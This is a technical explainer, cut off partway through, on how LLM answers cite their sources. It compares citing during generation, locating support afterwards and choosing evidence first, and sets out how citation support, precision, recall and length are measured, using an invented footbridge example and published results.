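# Citations in LLM answers: citing during generation, locating support afterwards, and how much a reader must read to check a claim

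## What a citation in an LLM answer is, and how its length and accuracy are measured

A large language model (LLM) writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Many products give the model a set of documents along with the user's question and ask it to answer from them. The model may still write things that the documents don't contain, so the products attach citations, which are pointers from part of the answer to the source text that should support it. How much a reader must read to check a claim depends on what the citation points to and whether the text there is enough to judge the claim.

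Take an invented case. Someone asks what became of the footbridge in the town of Harnley, and a model answers from a 700-word council report and a 500-word newspaper article:

> The Harnley footbridge closed in March 2019 after engineers found cracks in two of its cables. It reopened in 2021 and now carries about 3,000 people a day.

Three sentences in the documents hold the evidence, one in the report (A) and two in the article (B and C):

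- A: "After its engineers found cracks in two cables, the council closed the Harnley footbridge in March 2019, a decision that local traders criticised because the diversion added half a mile to the walk from the station."
- B: "The Harnley bridge reopened in 2021 with new cables and a wider deck, paid for by a grant from the regional transport fund."
- C: "Counters on the deck now record about 3,000 people a day, most of them on their way to the station."

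The system could cite the two documents whole, or these three sentences, or only the stretches that matter: A up to "2019", B up to "2021", C up to "day". Such a continuous stretch of source text, anywhere from a few words to several sentences, is a span. The reader's work differs a good deal:

| The citation points to | Words to read for the first sentence | Words to read for the second | Both |
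|---|---|---|---|
| Whole documents | 700 | 500 | 1,200 |
| Source sentences | 36 | 43 | 79 |
| Spans | 17 | 17 | 34 |

And a reader who doubts only the figure of 3,000 could get by with the 11 words from C. (Those 11 words don't name the bridge, which turns out to matter.)

Granularity means both the size of what a citation points to in the source (a document, paragraph, sentence or span) and the size of what it supports in the answer. A statement is the unit of the answer that carries a citation, usually a sentence, and a fact is one checkable piece of information inside it. The Harnley answer has two statements and, on a natural count, four facts (the closure, the cracks, the reopening and the daily traffic), or two per statement. This is slightly below the average in generated answers and summaries. *LAQuer* (Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of 2024,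 to split such texts into facts and got an average of 2.6 per sentence.

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) noticed in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* that when a sentence contains several facts, a citation mark at its end might cover everything before it or only the last claim. A system can avoid this ambiguity by placing a mark directly after each claim. *ALiiCE* (2024) provides a way to score answers marked like this, using the sentence's grammatical structure to extract the claim that belongs to each mark.

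### The moments at which a system can cite

In generation-time citation, the model produces citations in the same pass as the answer text. It writes a sentence, adds a citation, and goes on to the next sentence. In post-hoc localization, a separate step looks for supporting text after the answer is written. This step can use a search engine, a second model, or the same model with a new prompt.

In evidence-first generation, the model selects source spans first and then writes each sentence from them, so the spans serve as the sentence's citations. *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of this type. On-demand localization, the setting of LAQuer, is post-hoc localization run only for the words that a reader selects, such as "3,000 people a day". The selected words rarely make sense alone, so the system usually begins with decontextualization,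 which means rewriting the fact so that it can be understood by itself. In this example, the rewritten fact is "The Harnley footbridge now carries about 3,000 people a day".

In 2022, researchers tried both citing during generation and citing afterwards. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, trained GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind model, to write a claim, a document title and a quotation as a single string. This is generation-time citation because the model produces the quotation in the same pass as the claim. Inside the quotation, the software let the model produce only word sequences that occur in the retrieved document, so it could not misquote. Later that year, Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, added support to finished text from any model. Their system used the language model PaLM to write questions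 about the text, sent each question to Google Search, kept the most relevant four-sentence snippet, and edited the text where it disagreed with what the search had found. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023; a different Gao), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, published the ALCE benchmark. They split Wikipedia and a large web collection into 100-word passages, gave a model a few numbered passages per question, and told it to cite them by number in brackets after each sentence. On the hardest of their three question sets, about half of what the 2023 versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 generated lacked full support from the cited passages. Attribute First and LAQuer both use ALCE as a baseline, and much of the later scoring uses its rules.

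### Whether the cited text supports the statement

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) introduced the basic test, Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A statement s passes if an ordinary listener would affirm "According to P, s", where P is the cited text.

The human raters first judged whether they could understand the statement without seeing the source. They then saw the source and judged whether it supported all of the information in the statement. Hiding the source at first was crucial for keeping raters strict, because a reader who can see it will fill the gaps in a vague sentence without noticing. "It reopened in 2021" passes the first stage because the rater can tell from the previous sentence what "it" is. The rater then checks the full meaning, "The Harnley footbridge reopened in 2021", against B, which supports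 it.

AIS is a yes-or-no judgement, and one unsupported detail is enough for a no, so the score depends on how much text is judged at once. Suppose the system cites A for the first Harnley sentence but only B for the second, so that nothing supports the figure of 3,000. Rashkin and colleagues had raters judge whole outputs, which would give this answer a score of 0. In RARR, Gao and colleagues averaged over sentences, which would give 50%. Averaging over facts, as in LAQuer, would give 75%.

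A pass also leaves the truth of the claim open. If the council report has the wrong month, a model that repeats the month passes AIS. Menick and colleagues found their model citing misleading evidence even from authoritative sources, and warned that a claim can have a supporting quotation and still be false. (Nor does a pass show that the model used the cited text in producing the claim, which is the separate question of citation faithfulness.)

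Human raters are expensive, so most papers report AutoAIS, in which software makes the judgement. The usual tool has been a natural language inference model, a classifier that estimates whether one text entails another. Scores can depend heavily on whether the cited passages are tested separately or together. In RARR, Gao and colleagues compared each sentence with every evidence snippet separately and kept the best score. In ALCE, Gao and colleagues joined all the cited passages and tested them once. Suppose the second Harnley sentence is cited properly, with B and C as separate snippets. Neither snippet alone entails the whole sentence, so RARR's rule scores it near zero, while ALCE's rule gives it full marks because the two together entail it. RARR's snippets are four sentences long, which makes the problem rarer in practice, but it would be severe for short spans.

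*Attributed Question Answering* (Bohnet, Tran and colleagues, 2022) compared AutoAIS scores with the majority verdict of five raters, over a range of question-answering systems built from Google models of the time. Across systems, the two scores correlated at 0.96. For individual answers within a system, the correlation was much lower and varied between systems. When a system used AutoAIS to choose its own citations, people rated the result lower than the general trend predicted. AutoAIS is therefore a reasonable way to rank systems that haven't optimised for it, but a poor way to check whether a particular citation supports its answer.

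More recent papers tend to use an LLM to judge whether a citation supports a statement. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3-Next-80B, whose verdicts agreed exactly with human annotations 81% of the time. Random errors would mostly cancel out over tens of thousands of statements, but a systematic leniency towards long passages, for example, would not. Automatic judges are particularly weak at identifying partial support. *Towards Fine-Grained Citation Evaluation in Generated Text* (Zhang, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2024) tested how well automatic metrics distinguish full, partial and no support, and no metric was best on all of its evaluations.

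### Recall, precision and F1

AIS asks about a statement. Citation recall and precision score an answer with all its marks. Recall is the share of statements that their cited text, taken together, fully supports. Precision is the share of citations that are relevant to their statement. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a system cites A for the first Harnley sentence, and A, B and C for the second. The citations fully support both sentences, so recall is 100%. To measure precision in ALCE, Gao and colleagues count a citation as irrelevant if it can't support the statement alone and the other citations still support the statement without it. The second use of A meets both conditions. B meets only the first, because without B nothing supports the year 2021. C also meets only the first. Three of the four citations are therefore relevant,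 so precision is 75% and F1 is 1.5/1.75, or 86%.

ALCE's rule deliberately does not require a minimal set of citations. If two articles each supported the whole sentence, citing both would not lower precision. ALCE allows this because careful human writers do the same and readers may welcome it, for example in medical advice. An answer can therefore have high precision and still cite a great deal of text. Citing the whole council report for the first sentence and the whole article for the second gives perfect recall and precision, but the cited text is 1,200 words long. *LongCite* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) added a length measure to its benchmark, LongBench-Cite, partly to catch models that would cite the entire context for every statement.

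The definitions agree on that well-cited answer but differ when support is partial. For example, the system might omit C, citing A for the first sentence and A and B for the second.

| Scoring rules | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (human raters) | 50% | 33% | 40% |
| ALCE, Gao and colleagues | 50% | 33% | 40% |
| LongBench-Cite, Zhang and colleagues | 75% | 67% | 71% |

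Under the human rules, a citation that supports part of a statement gets credit only if the citations together support the whole statement and no single one does. No citation here supports the 3,000, so B gets no credit. B also gets none under ALCE, which assigns zero precision to every citation of a statement that lacks full support. In LongBench-Cite, the judge, GPT-4o, gives half a point of recall for partial support and counts a citation as relevant if it supports any key point, as B does. Wang and colleagues use similar judgements but compute F1 for each statement before averaging, which gives a score of 75% for the same answer.

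The difference in the invented bridge example also appears in real results. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) reports scores for gpt-3.5-turbo under ALCE's metric and under its own. Precision is 39.5% under ALCE's metric and 72.3% under the paper's, while recall is similar (23.7% and 26.1%).

Papers also differ over which sentences need a citation. Liu and colleagues required one for every statement about the external world, even one as obvious as "The Pope is Catholic", and exempted only sentences such as questions to the user and the system's remarks about itself. By this strict standard, their audit of four commercial search engines in early 2023 (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat) found that 51.5% of sentences had full support and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence. In LongBench-Cite, an uncited opening or summary sentence gets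 a full point of recall, which raises the average of a model that writes many of them. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, counted 300 evaluation metrics in 134 papers and found the terminology inconsistent, so a "citation F1" score is hard to interpret without its definition.

### Why reported citation lengths don't compare

Citation length is less well defined than accuracy because papers differ in what they count and what they divide by. For LongBench-Cite, Zhang and colleagues report the average number of tokens in a cited snippet. Slobodkin and colleagues report the tokens of all cited text per sentence of the answer. Hirsch and colleagues report content words per fact, leaving out words such as "the" and "in".

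The same highlighting on the same page gives different lengths depending on how it is counted. The Harnley spans total 34 words in three snippets, which is about 11 words per snippet or 17 per statement. Without stop words, 21 words remain, or about 5 for each of the four facts.

No fixed factor converts one measure of citation length into another, either. On multi-document summarisation, Slobodkin and colleagues measured 75 tokens per sentence for a variant of Attribute First and 844 for ALCE-style citation of whole documents. Hirsch and colleagues ran the same two methods on the same kind of task and measured 33 content words per fact for Attribute First and 979 for ALCE. The Attribute First figure fell by more than half, while the ALCE figure rose. The generated summaries need not be the same in both studies, so some of the change may come from the summaries rather than the measure.

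The count per snippet is also flawed, because it ignores how many snippets there are. Suppose one system supports a statement with five snippets of 40 tokens each, and another with a single paragraph of 128 tokens. LongBench-Cite's measure gives 40 for the first and 128 for the second, so the first appears about three times as fine-grained, even though its reader has to read 200 tokens instead of 128. The five snippets may also be in five different places, and token counts don't include the work of finding and understanding each one.

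Wang and colleagues define granularity as the number of sentences in one citable chunk, and citation volume as that number times the number of chunks cited. Citing two chunks gives a volume of 16 if each has eight sentences, but only 2 if each has one. Comparing these two cases directly would mix the effect of chunk size with the effect of the amount of evidence cited. They therefore sort statements into bands by volume and compare granularities only within a band. Few earlier length figures control for volume in this way.

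### How much text human annotators found necessary

A cleaner baseline would be the text that a perfect citation system would show. Hirsch and colleagues estimated it from SPARK, a set of news summaries in which human annotators had marked the source text behind each piece of the summary. These are average lengths in characters, all counted the same way:

| The citation points to | To support one fact | To support one sentence |
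|---|---|---|
| Source spans | 128 | 231 |
| Source sentences | 279 | 485 |
| Whole documents | 4,680 | 7,227 |

The text of LAQuer doesn't match its table on one figure. The text gives 278.5 characters for a whole sentence cited with spans, and reports a 54% saving from narrowing this to a single fact, at 128 characters. In the table, 278.5 is the figure for a fact cited with source sentences. The figure for a sentence cited with spans is 231.4, which makes the saving about 45%. The conference version has the same mismatch.

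Nearly all of the reduction in reading comes from citing spans of the source instead of whole documents, though either percentage can suggest otherwise. For a sentence of the answer, this change removes about 7,000 characters. Citing support for a single fact instead of the whole sentence removes another 103, perhaps seventeen words.

Citing each fact separately saves reading when the reader doubts one fact, but the saving also shrinks quickly as they check more. Facts in the same sentence share some of their evidence (a name, a date, the sentence that introduces the subject), so the per-fact lengths add up to more than the length for the whole sentence. Someone who checks two facts separately is shown 256 characters, compared with 231 for the whole sentence, though they may skip what they have just read.

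These figures describe ideal citations, because they come from people who had found the right passages. A system's 128-character citation saves the reader no work if it points to the wrong text.

### Putting length and accuracy together

A short citation that fails sends the reader off into the source. The total, meaning all the text a reader must read to settle a claim, including whatever they read when the cited text falls short, is the reading length. A homemade formula, which none of the papers above uses, gives a rough idea of it:

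expected reading length = c + (1 − s) × F

Here c is the length of the cited text, s is the share of claims that the cited text supports, and F is how much more the reader reads when it doesn't support a claim. All three must be measured per the same unit, so if c is a length per fact, s has to be a support rate per fact.

This example uses the SPARK lengths, the 4,680 characters of whole documents as F, and two made-up support rates. If spans support 90% of facts, a reader must read an average of 128 + 0.10 × 4,680, or 596 characters. If source sentences support 95%, the average is 279 + 0.05 × 4,680, or 513 characters, so the longer citation requires less reading. In general, extra cited text reduces the average when it is shorter than F times the increase in s. Here, the 151 additional characters do so if they raise the support rate by more than about 3.2 percentage points.

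That result depends heavily on F. If the link opens the document at the highlighted span, and the missing context is usually in the same paragraph, F might be 500 characters. Checking a claim then takes 178 characters of reading with spans and 304 with source sentences, and the source sentences would have to support 30 percentage points more of the claims to require as little reading as spans. But if the source contains no support at all, the reader may have to read all of it to be sure. The right F therefore depends partly on the interface and partly on how often the model makes things up.

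The choice of s needs care because it depends on whether the fact is checked as written in the answer or in decontextualized form. The 11 words that don't name the bridge look sufficient for the fact as written, but not for the decontextualized fact, which names the Harnley footbridge, so a cautious reader will look further. For Attribute First on news summaries, Hirsch and colleagues measured AutoAIS at 80% with the facts as written and 58% with the facts decontextualized. With F at 4,680 characters, that 22-point difference changes the reading per fact by more than a thousand characters.

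The formula also assumes that readers notice when the cited text is not enough. A reader who doesn't notice will stop after c characters and believe the claim, which makes them the most efficient reader by this measure. For such readers, 1 − s is the share of claims they accept on insufficient evidence, rather than a measure of extra reading.

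## Citing while writing the answer

To cite while it writes, a model needs a short name for every piece of the source. In LongCite, Zhang and colleagues split the source into sentences and put a numbered tag in front of each one. The prompt gives the model the numbered source, the reader's question and one worked example, and tells it to follow every factual statement with the numbers of the sentences it used. The 1,200 words about the Harnley footbridge might come to 52 sentences, with A as number 12, B as 34 and C as 41. The model would then produce something like this:

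> The Harnley footbridge closed in March 2019 after engineers found cracks in two of its cables. [12-12]
>
> It reopened in 2021 and now carries about 3,000 people a day. [34-34][41-41]

Each pair of brackets holds the numbers of a snippet's first and last sentences, so [34-36] cites three consecutive sentences. In the raw output, tags also mark where each statement and each list of numbers begins and ends. Introductory and summarising sentences get an empty list to show that they need no citation. The software then removes the tags, looks up the numbered sentences, and displays or links to them.

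The model has finished a statement before it picks the numbers. It picks them with the source, the question and everything it has written so far in view, including its earlier citations. A citation therefore can't change the statement it belongs to, though it can affect the ones after it. (Xia, Wang and colleagues, in *Ground Every Sentence*, put the reference before the claim, which makes theirs an evidence-first method.)

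A pointer such as [34-34] takes around five tokens, depending on how the model splits up numbers and brackets. Writing out B and C in full would take more than fifty. Because a pointer takes the same number of tokens however much text it covers, the format does nothing to keep citations short, even though a long range gives the reader much more to read. In one sample output from LongCite, the range [89-97] cites nine sentences for a single statement. A sentence number also can't point to anything smaller than a sentence, so the reader of the Harnley answer gets the 79 words of the three full sentences, although 34 would be enough.

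### What models did with only a prompt

Zhang and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 with this format on LongBench-Cite, a set of 1,000 questions in English and Chinese about long documents. GPT-4o rated the correctness of each answer with the citations removed. The correctness ratio is that rating divided by the rating the same model gets when it doesn't have to cite. The figures below are averages over the benchmark's datasets.

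| Prompted model (2024) | Citation F1 | Tokens per snippet | Correctness without citing | Correctness when citing | Correctness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 67.2 | 132 | 78.3 | 77.6 | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 65.6 | 220 | 78.2 | 69.4 | 88% |
| GLM-4 | 65.4 | 169 | 77.2 | 73.7 | 95% |
| Mistral Large | 51.5 | 132 | 76.4 | 73.6 | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40.4 | 174 | 65.5 | 62.0 | 95% |
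| GLM-4-9B | 27.2 | 96 | 70.8 | 62.3 | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7 | 100 | 60.2 | 52.1 | 86% |

GPT-4o's snippets averaged about six sentences, so it was effectively citing paragraphs in a sentence-level format. The two smallest models cited shorter snippets, but they often broke the format or made factual statements without citations.

All seven models gave less correct answers when they had to cite. The loss depended heavily on the task. GPT-4o kept 97% of its correctness on Chinese web-search questions but only 75% when it summarised government reports. Zhang and colleagues blame the citation format, which differs from what the models saw in their final stage of training. But training on citations doesn't always fix this. In *C2-Cite*, Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained on answers with citations was less correct than one trained without them. They suspect that the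 citation markers draw the model's attention away from the content.

These losses come from two-year-old models, and they may well be smaller today, at least for formats used in the model's training. OpenAI's developer guide *Citation formatting* recommends markers that closely match the ones OpenAI uses in training. It warns that unfamiliar formats cause citation errors, especially when the model is set to reason briefly or has a hard task to solve at the same time.

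### How LongCite trains the skill

Few existing datasets pair long documents with precise citations, so Zhang and colleagues had GLM-4, a large model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, produce one. Their pipeline goes from coarse citations to fine ones in four stages:

1. GLM-4 reads a long document, proposes questions about it, and answers one of them in the ordinary way, without citations.
2. Software cuts the document into 128-token chunks and uses each sentence of the answer to search for related chunks, keeping about 40 in all. GLM-4 reads these and adds chunk numbers to the finished answer without changing its words.
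3. A chunk may start or stop in the middle of a sentence, so the software joins each cited chunk to its neighbours and numbers the complete sentences. GLM-4 then picks the range of sentences that supports the statement, or reports that it found none.
4. The software discards any example in which fewer than 20% of the statements have a citation, on the assumption that such an answer came partly from the model's memory.

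This produced 44,600 examples from 50,000 documents. Zhang and colleagues mixed them with 76,000 general examples and trained two small models. LongCite-8B, built on Llama 3.1 8B, reached a citation F1 of 72.0 with 85 tokens per snippet, beating GPT-4o by 6.4 points with snippets well under half as long. LongCite-9B, built on GLM-4-9B, reached 69.2 with 91 tokens per snippet.

The LongCite models cite as they write, but they were trained on answers to which GLM-4 had added every citation after the answer was complete. Zhang and colleagues chose this order because asking for the answer and its citations together had made the answers worse. Both trained models scored higher on the benchmark than the pipeline that produced their training data, which reached 65.8 when run with GLM-4.

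Some parts of the data mattered much more than others. On LongBench-Chat, the 50 real user queries in the benchmark, LongCite-9B had an F1 of 63.6. This fell to 61.2 without the filter in the fourth stage, and to 6.3 when the model was trained on the same questions and answers without citations and then prompted to cite. Replacing the chunk stages with a direct search for individual sentences gave an F1 of only 50.1. Zhang and colleagues think this is because such a search returns scattered numbers, such as [3][7][15], which are harder to learn than ranges. Ranges are also easier to read, although they can include sentences that the claim doesn't need.

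Citing seemed to improve the trained models' answers. Their correctness scores were 107% and 109% of those of models trained on the same questions and answers without the citations. In one sample, the model trained without citations listed another company's office addresses as Duke Energy's, while LongCite-9B cited the sentence that puts the headquarters in Charlotte and answered correctly. Zhang and colleagues think the citation numbers also help the model keep track of which parts of a long document it has already covered. But the models trained without citations are a rather weak baseline. The ordinary chat version of GLM-4-9B scored 70.8 without citing, and LongCite-9B scored 70.4 with citations. For that model, the training seems to have removed the penalty for citing without making the answers better.

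The F1 scores also favor longer snippets, which are more likely to include the evidence. On government reports, GLM-4 beat LongCite-9B by 87.1 to 68.2, but its snippets had 188 tokens compared with LongCite-9B's 86, an advantage Zhang and colleagues call unfair. GPT-4o is also a stricter judge than people are. On LongBench-Chat, it gave LongCite-8B an F1 of 67.4, while human annotators gave it 82.6, though both ranked the three models compared in the same order. The cited snippets often contained phrases such as "he" or "our method", and GPT-4o marked them down for it, although a reader who sees the snippet in the document could often work out what such phrases refer to.

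### Using the model's own probabilities to improve its citations

A model trained with LongCite can learn only what GLM-4's citations contain. *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a training signal that needs no labelled citations. The signal comes from context ablation, which is removing parts of the source and measuring how the probability of the model's answer changes.

Let r be a statement, C the whole source, and E the sentences that the model cites for r. The model can compute p(r | C), the probability of writing exactly r after reading C. (The question and the earlier part of the answer stay in place throughout.) The first score is the probability drop, which shows how much the statement depends on the cited sentences:

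drop = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)

The second is the probability hold, which shows how well the cited sentences do on their own:

hold = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

The reward is the sum of the two. The term log p(r | C) cancels out, which leaves

reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)

Take the second Harnley statement, and suppose that its log probability given both documents is −8. The other values here are also made up:

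| Cited text | Log probability with only this text | Log probability without this text | Drop | Hold | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | −13 | −14 | 6 | −5 | 1 |
| B and C | −8.5 | −20 | 12 | −0.5 | 11.5 |
| Both documents in full | −8 | −22 | 14 | 0 | 14 |

Without B, the model has no source for 2021, and the statement becomes about 400 times less likely (e^6). But B alone doesn't provide the figure of 3,000, so the hold is poor. Citing both B and C fixes this.

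As the last row shows, citing everything gets the highest reward, because the formula has no penalty for length. Chuang and colleagues therefore had to control length separately in both of the ways they used the reward.

The reward also measures whether the model relied on the cited text, called citation faithfulness, which is slightly different from whether the text supports the claim. If another sentence in the article repeated the date of the reopening, removing B would hardly lower the probability, even though B is a perfectly good citation.

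The simpler use of the reward is best-of-N selection. The model, LongCite-8B, writes its whole answer, then samples ten alternative citation lists for each statement, of which about five are distinct, and keeps the one with the highest reward. The wording of the answer doesn't change. To limit length, Chuang and colleagues exclude any list that cites more than 384 tokens, unless it cites only one sentence. In one of their examples, a statement about privacy law needed sentences 302, 303 and 306. The model's original citation left out 302 and included the irrelevant 305, for a reward of 0.547. The selected list had the right three sentences, and its reward was only slightly higher, at 0.578.

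Sampling and scoring alternative citations takes extra computation for every answer, so Chuang and colleagues also trained the model to produce the better citations directly. They used SimPO, which trains on pairs of outputs to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Both outputs in a pair contained the same statements, one with the original citations and the other with the best-scoring ones. About 2,000 documents and questions were enough to train the model this way.

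The winning citations tended to be a little longer, so a model trained on these pairs could learn simply to cite more. To prevent this, Chuang and colleagues made both citations in each pair cover the same number of sentences. They added random nearby sentences to the original citation if it had fewer than the winner, and removed some if it had more.

This step was essential. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several Wikipedia articles, training with balanced pairs raised the model's F1 from 64.1 to 71.5. Training with unbalanced pairs lowered it to 60.5, and the average snippet across the benchmark grew to 152.9 tokens. Extending balanced training to 8,000 examples brought F1 back down to 64.4 and lengthened snippets to 195.2 tokens.

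### What the longer citations mean for a reader

The average recall over the whole benchmark is calculated here from the scores that Chuang and colleagues report for each dataset.

| Version of LongCite-8B | Citation F1 | Average recall | Tokens per snippet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 73.8 | 70.3 | 83.5 |
| With best-of-N selection | 77.5 | 74.0 | 93.4 |
| With preference training | 77.9 | 74.4 | 105.7 |
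| With both | 79.1 | 76.1 | 94.7 |

(The starting model's 73.8 is higher than the 72.0 in LongCite because Chuang and colleagues ran the model again themselves.)

Preference training raised F1 by 4.1 points and made snippets 27% longer. Part of this gain could come from the length alone, and Chuang and colleagues tested this for best-of-N selection on HotpotQA. Always choosing the longest candidate raised F1 only from 64.1 to 65.1, even though snippets grew to 139.8 tokens. With a tighter limit of 256 tokens, selecting by the reward raised F1 to 66.4 while snippets stayed at 84.5 tokens, practically the original length. The usual limit gave 68.8, so about half of the improvement from selection came with practically no extra text for the reader to check.

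The reading-length formula can be applied roughly to preference training. Longer citations save reading if the extra text is shorter than F (the further reading after a failed citation) times the increase in the support rate. The closest measure of the support rate here is recall, though it gives half a point for partial support. Recall rose by 4.2 percentage points, and snippets grew by 22 tokens. The longer citations therefore save reading if F is more than about 530 tokens, or some 400 words, with one snippet per statement, and twice that with two.

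A reader who would otherwise have to search a document of several thousand words therefore reads less overall, but one who can usually find the missing sentence next to the highlighted one reads more than before, and gets about four more supported statements in every hundred. Combining training and selection is better for both readers because its threshold is only about 190 tokens, but it requires the extra computation again.

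### Making sure that the cited text exists

A model that writes out quotations can get them slightly wrong or invent them. Having the model cite sentence numbers largely avoids this, because software then copies the wording from the source. The model can still write a number that doesn't exist, such as [97-97] for a source with 52 sentences. The simplest remedy is to check each number and drop the invalid ones. The software library citeformer instead prevents the model from writing invalid numbers. It asks an OpenAI model for a structured answer in which each piece of text has its own list of citation numbers, and it allows only numbers from 1 to N, where N is the number of sources.

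Constrained decoding can give the same guarantee for quotations, as DeepMind's GopherCite showed in 2022. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token it could write next. While the model is quoting, the software sets the probability to zero for every token that would not continue a passage in the document. After "Counters on the deck now record about", the only possible continuation is "3,000". The model can stop partway through a sentence, so it can cite the 11 words of C that matter instead of all 20. But it has to write out every quoted word, and if it starts quoting the wrong sentence, it can only continue that sentence or stop.

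None of these guarantees means that the cited sentence supports the claim. A citation of B for the figure of 3,000 passes every such check because B is a real sentence in a real article.

Yu and colleagues tried to give the citation markers some meaning of their own. A marker such as "[3]" is a generic symbol that appears in many unrelated texts, and only the prompt connects it to a particular document. Their system, C2-Cite, sets the embedding of the marker for document 3 (the list of numbers that represents the marker inside the model) to the average of the embeddings of all the tokens in that document. As the model writes, a small classifier determines whether the next token should be a word or a citation. For a citation, the system compares the model's internal state with the average for each document and picks the best match, so it can only cite documents that it was given.

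With Llama 3 8B on the three question sets of ALCE, C2-Cite had an average citation F1 of 53.2, against 50.3 for Front, the best earlier method in the comparison. Correctness also rose, from 20.7 to 24.3. When Yu and colleagues put the ordinary marker embeddings back, F1 fell by about a quarter. However, C2-Cite cites each retrieved document whole. In ALCE these are 100-word passages, already longer than all three Harnley sentences together, and an average over a much longer document would probably contain little information about any one sentence in it.

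Separate software can also add citations while the answer appears. Each time the model finishes a sentence, the software compares it with the sentences in the source and cites the most similar one. The reader gets citations as early as with LongCite, but the model doesn't choose them. Some source sentence is always the most similar, so even an invented claim gets a citation unless the software first checks whether the claim should have one.

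### What commercial interfaces offer

Anthropic released a citation feature for developers in January 2025. Its current documentation, *Citations*, describes a scheme close to LongCite's. Software divides each document into sentences, and Claude can cite one sentence or several in a row. Claude writes its citations in a compact internal format, which the software converts into the quoted text and its location. For plain text, the location is a range of characters. For a PDF, it is a range of pages, so a reader given only the location would have to search the page, but the response also includes the quoted sentence. Developers can also supply their own units, such as the turns of a transcript, which the software does not divide further.

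The answer arrives in blocks of text, each with its own citations, and a block can be shorter than a sentence. In the documentation's example, "the grass is green" and "the sky is blue" are in the same sentence but have separate sources. In the Harnley answer, the claim about the reopening could cite B and the claim about daily traffic could cite C. A reader who doubts the 3,000 figure would then have to read 20 words instead of 43.

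Anthropic guarantees that the citations point to real places in the documents, but scanned PDFs without extractable text can't be cited. An answer requested purely as structured data may contain few citations or none, and even with the recommended prompt, Anthropic doesn't promise a citation for every value. At launch, Anthropic (2025) reported that the feature outperformed most custom-built systems in its internal tests, with recall up to 15% higher. Endex, a customer that builds software for financial firms, said that invented sources and formatting problems had fallen from 10% to zero.

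Chuang and colleagues tested the feature on LongBench-Cite soon after its release, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its F1 was 81.3, the highest of any system they tried, and its snippets averaged 88.8 tokens. Nearly everything it cited was relevant (precision averaged about 95% over the five groups of tasks), but the citations often didn't cover the whole statement (recall averaged only 74%, about the same as the 8-billion-parameter model after preference training).

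The results also depended heavily on the software that splits the text. At first the feature failed to divide Chinese documents into sentences, and its citations to those documents averaged about 800 tokens. Chuang and colleagues had to split the text themselves to get the lengths and scores above.

OpenAI leaves more of the design to the developer. Its guide describes citing whole documents, blocks such as paragraphs, or ranges of lines. Each citation has an opening marker, the name of the source, an optional range such as L8-L13, and a closing marker. The guide recommends blocks for most systems because line ranges are harder for the model. The developer is again choosing between shorter cited passages and more accurate citations, and the recommended setting gives the reader a block such as a paragraph to read.

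The company Cohere offers citing during generation and citing afterwards as two settings of one interface. According to Cohere's *RAG Citations*, the "fast" setting adds citations as the model writes, but they are slightly less precise. The "accurate" setting adds them after the model finishes its answer, which can take slightly longer. Cohere gives no figures for the difference between the settings, but it has made "accurate" the default.

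## Choosing the evidence before writing each sentence

A model that cites as it writes picks each citation after finishing the statement, so it has to find support for what it has already written. Evidence-first generation chooses the evidence first, then writes the statement from it. *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin et al.) applies this method to answering questions from long web documents and to summarising several news articles about the same events.

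### The three steps

Their main experiments used Gemini Pro, a Google model of December 2023, with instructions and a few worked examples at each step.

First, the model reads the documents (and the question, if there is one) and copies out the stretches that matter, word for word. The prompts limit it to roughly 100 words for a question and 200 for a summary. Software then searches the documents for each copied stretch and drops any that it can't find, so a misquotation can't become a citation. From the two Harnley documents, the model might copy four spans:

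1. "After its engineers found cracks in two cables, the council closed the Harnley footbridge in March 2019"
2. "the diversion added half a mile to the walk from the station"
3. "The Harnley bridge reopened in 2021"
4. "Counters on the deck now record about 3,000 people a day"

Second, the model plans the sentences. It receives the documents with the spans highlighted and numbered, and returns an ordered list of groups of spans, one group for each sentence. Here the plan could be {1}, {3, 4}. The planning step can leave out span 2 because it doesn't help explain what happened to the bridge.

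Third, the model writes the sentences one at a time. For each, it gets the spans of one group and all the sentences it has written so far, with the instruction to cover everything in the highlighted spans and nothing else. If s₁ to sᵢ are the sentences so far and Cᵢ₊₁ is the next group, the aim is to find the sentence sᵢ₊₁ that maximises

p(sᵢ₊₁ | s₁, …, sᵢ, Cᵢ₊₁)

In practice, the model generates the next sentence at a low temperature, which makes it favour its most probable words. It uses span 1 to write "The Harnley footbridge closed in March 2019 after engineers found cracks in two of its cables." It then uses that sentence and spans 3 and 4 to write "It reopened in 2021 and now carries about 3,000 people a day." The second sentence cites spans 3 and 4, which total 17 words, without a separate search for support.

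The earlier sentences help the text read well. Slobodkin and colleagues repeated the third step without them and compared 113 sentences. About 30% were more cohesive when the model had the earlier text, mostly because it could refer back to people and things it had already named. Without that text, one summary about the actors Idina Menzel and Taye Diggs began all five sentences with both their names. But a sentence beginning with "It" depends on text outside its own citation, which may be one reason the method did so much worse when Hirsch and colleagues tested it on decontextualized facts.

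Slobodkin and colleagues also tried a variant that merges the second and third steps. After selecting the spans, the model plans and drafts each sentence in a single call, then revises the drafts into a final text. Their most quoted results come from this variant, which is also the only one evaluated by people.

### Much shorter citations, with mixed effects on support

The baseline was ALCE-style citation, in which the same Gemini model cites whole documents as it writes.

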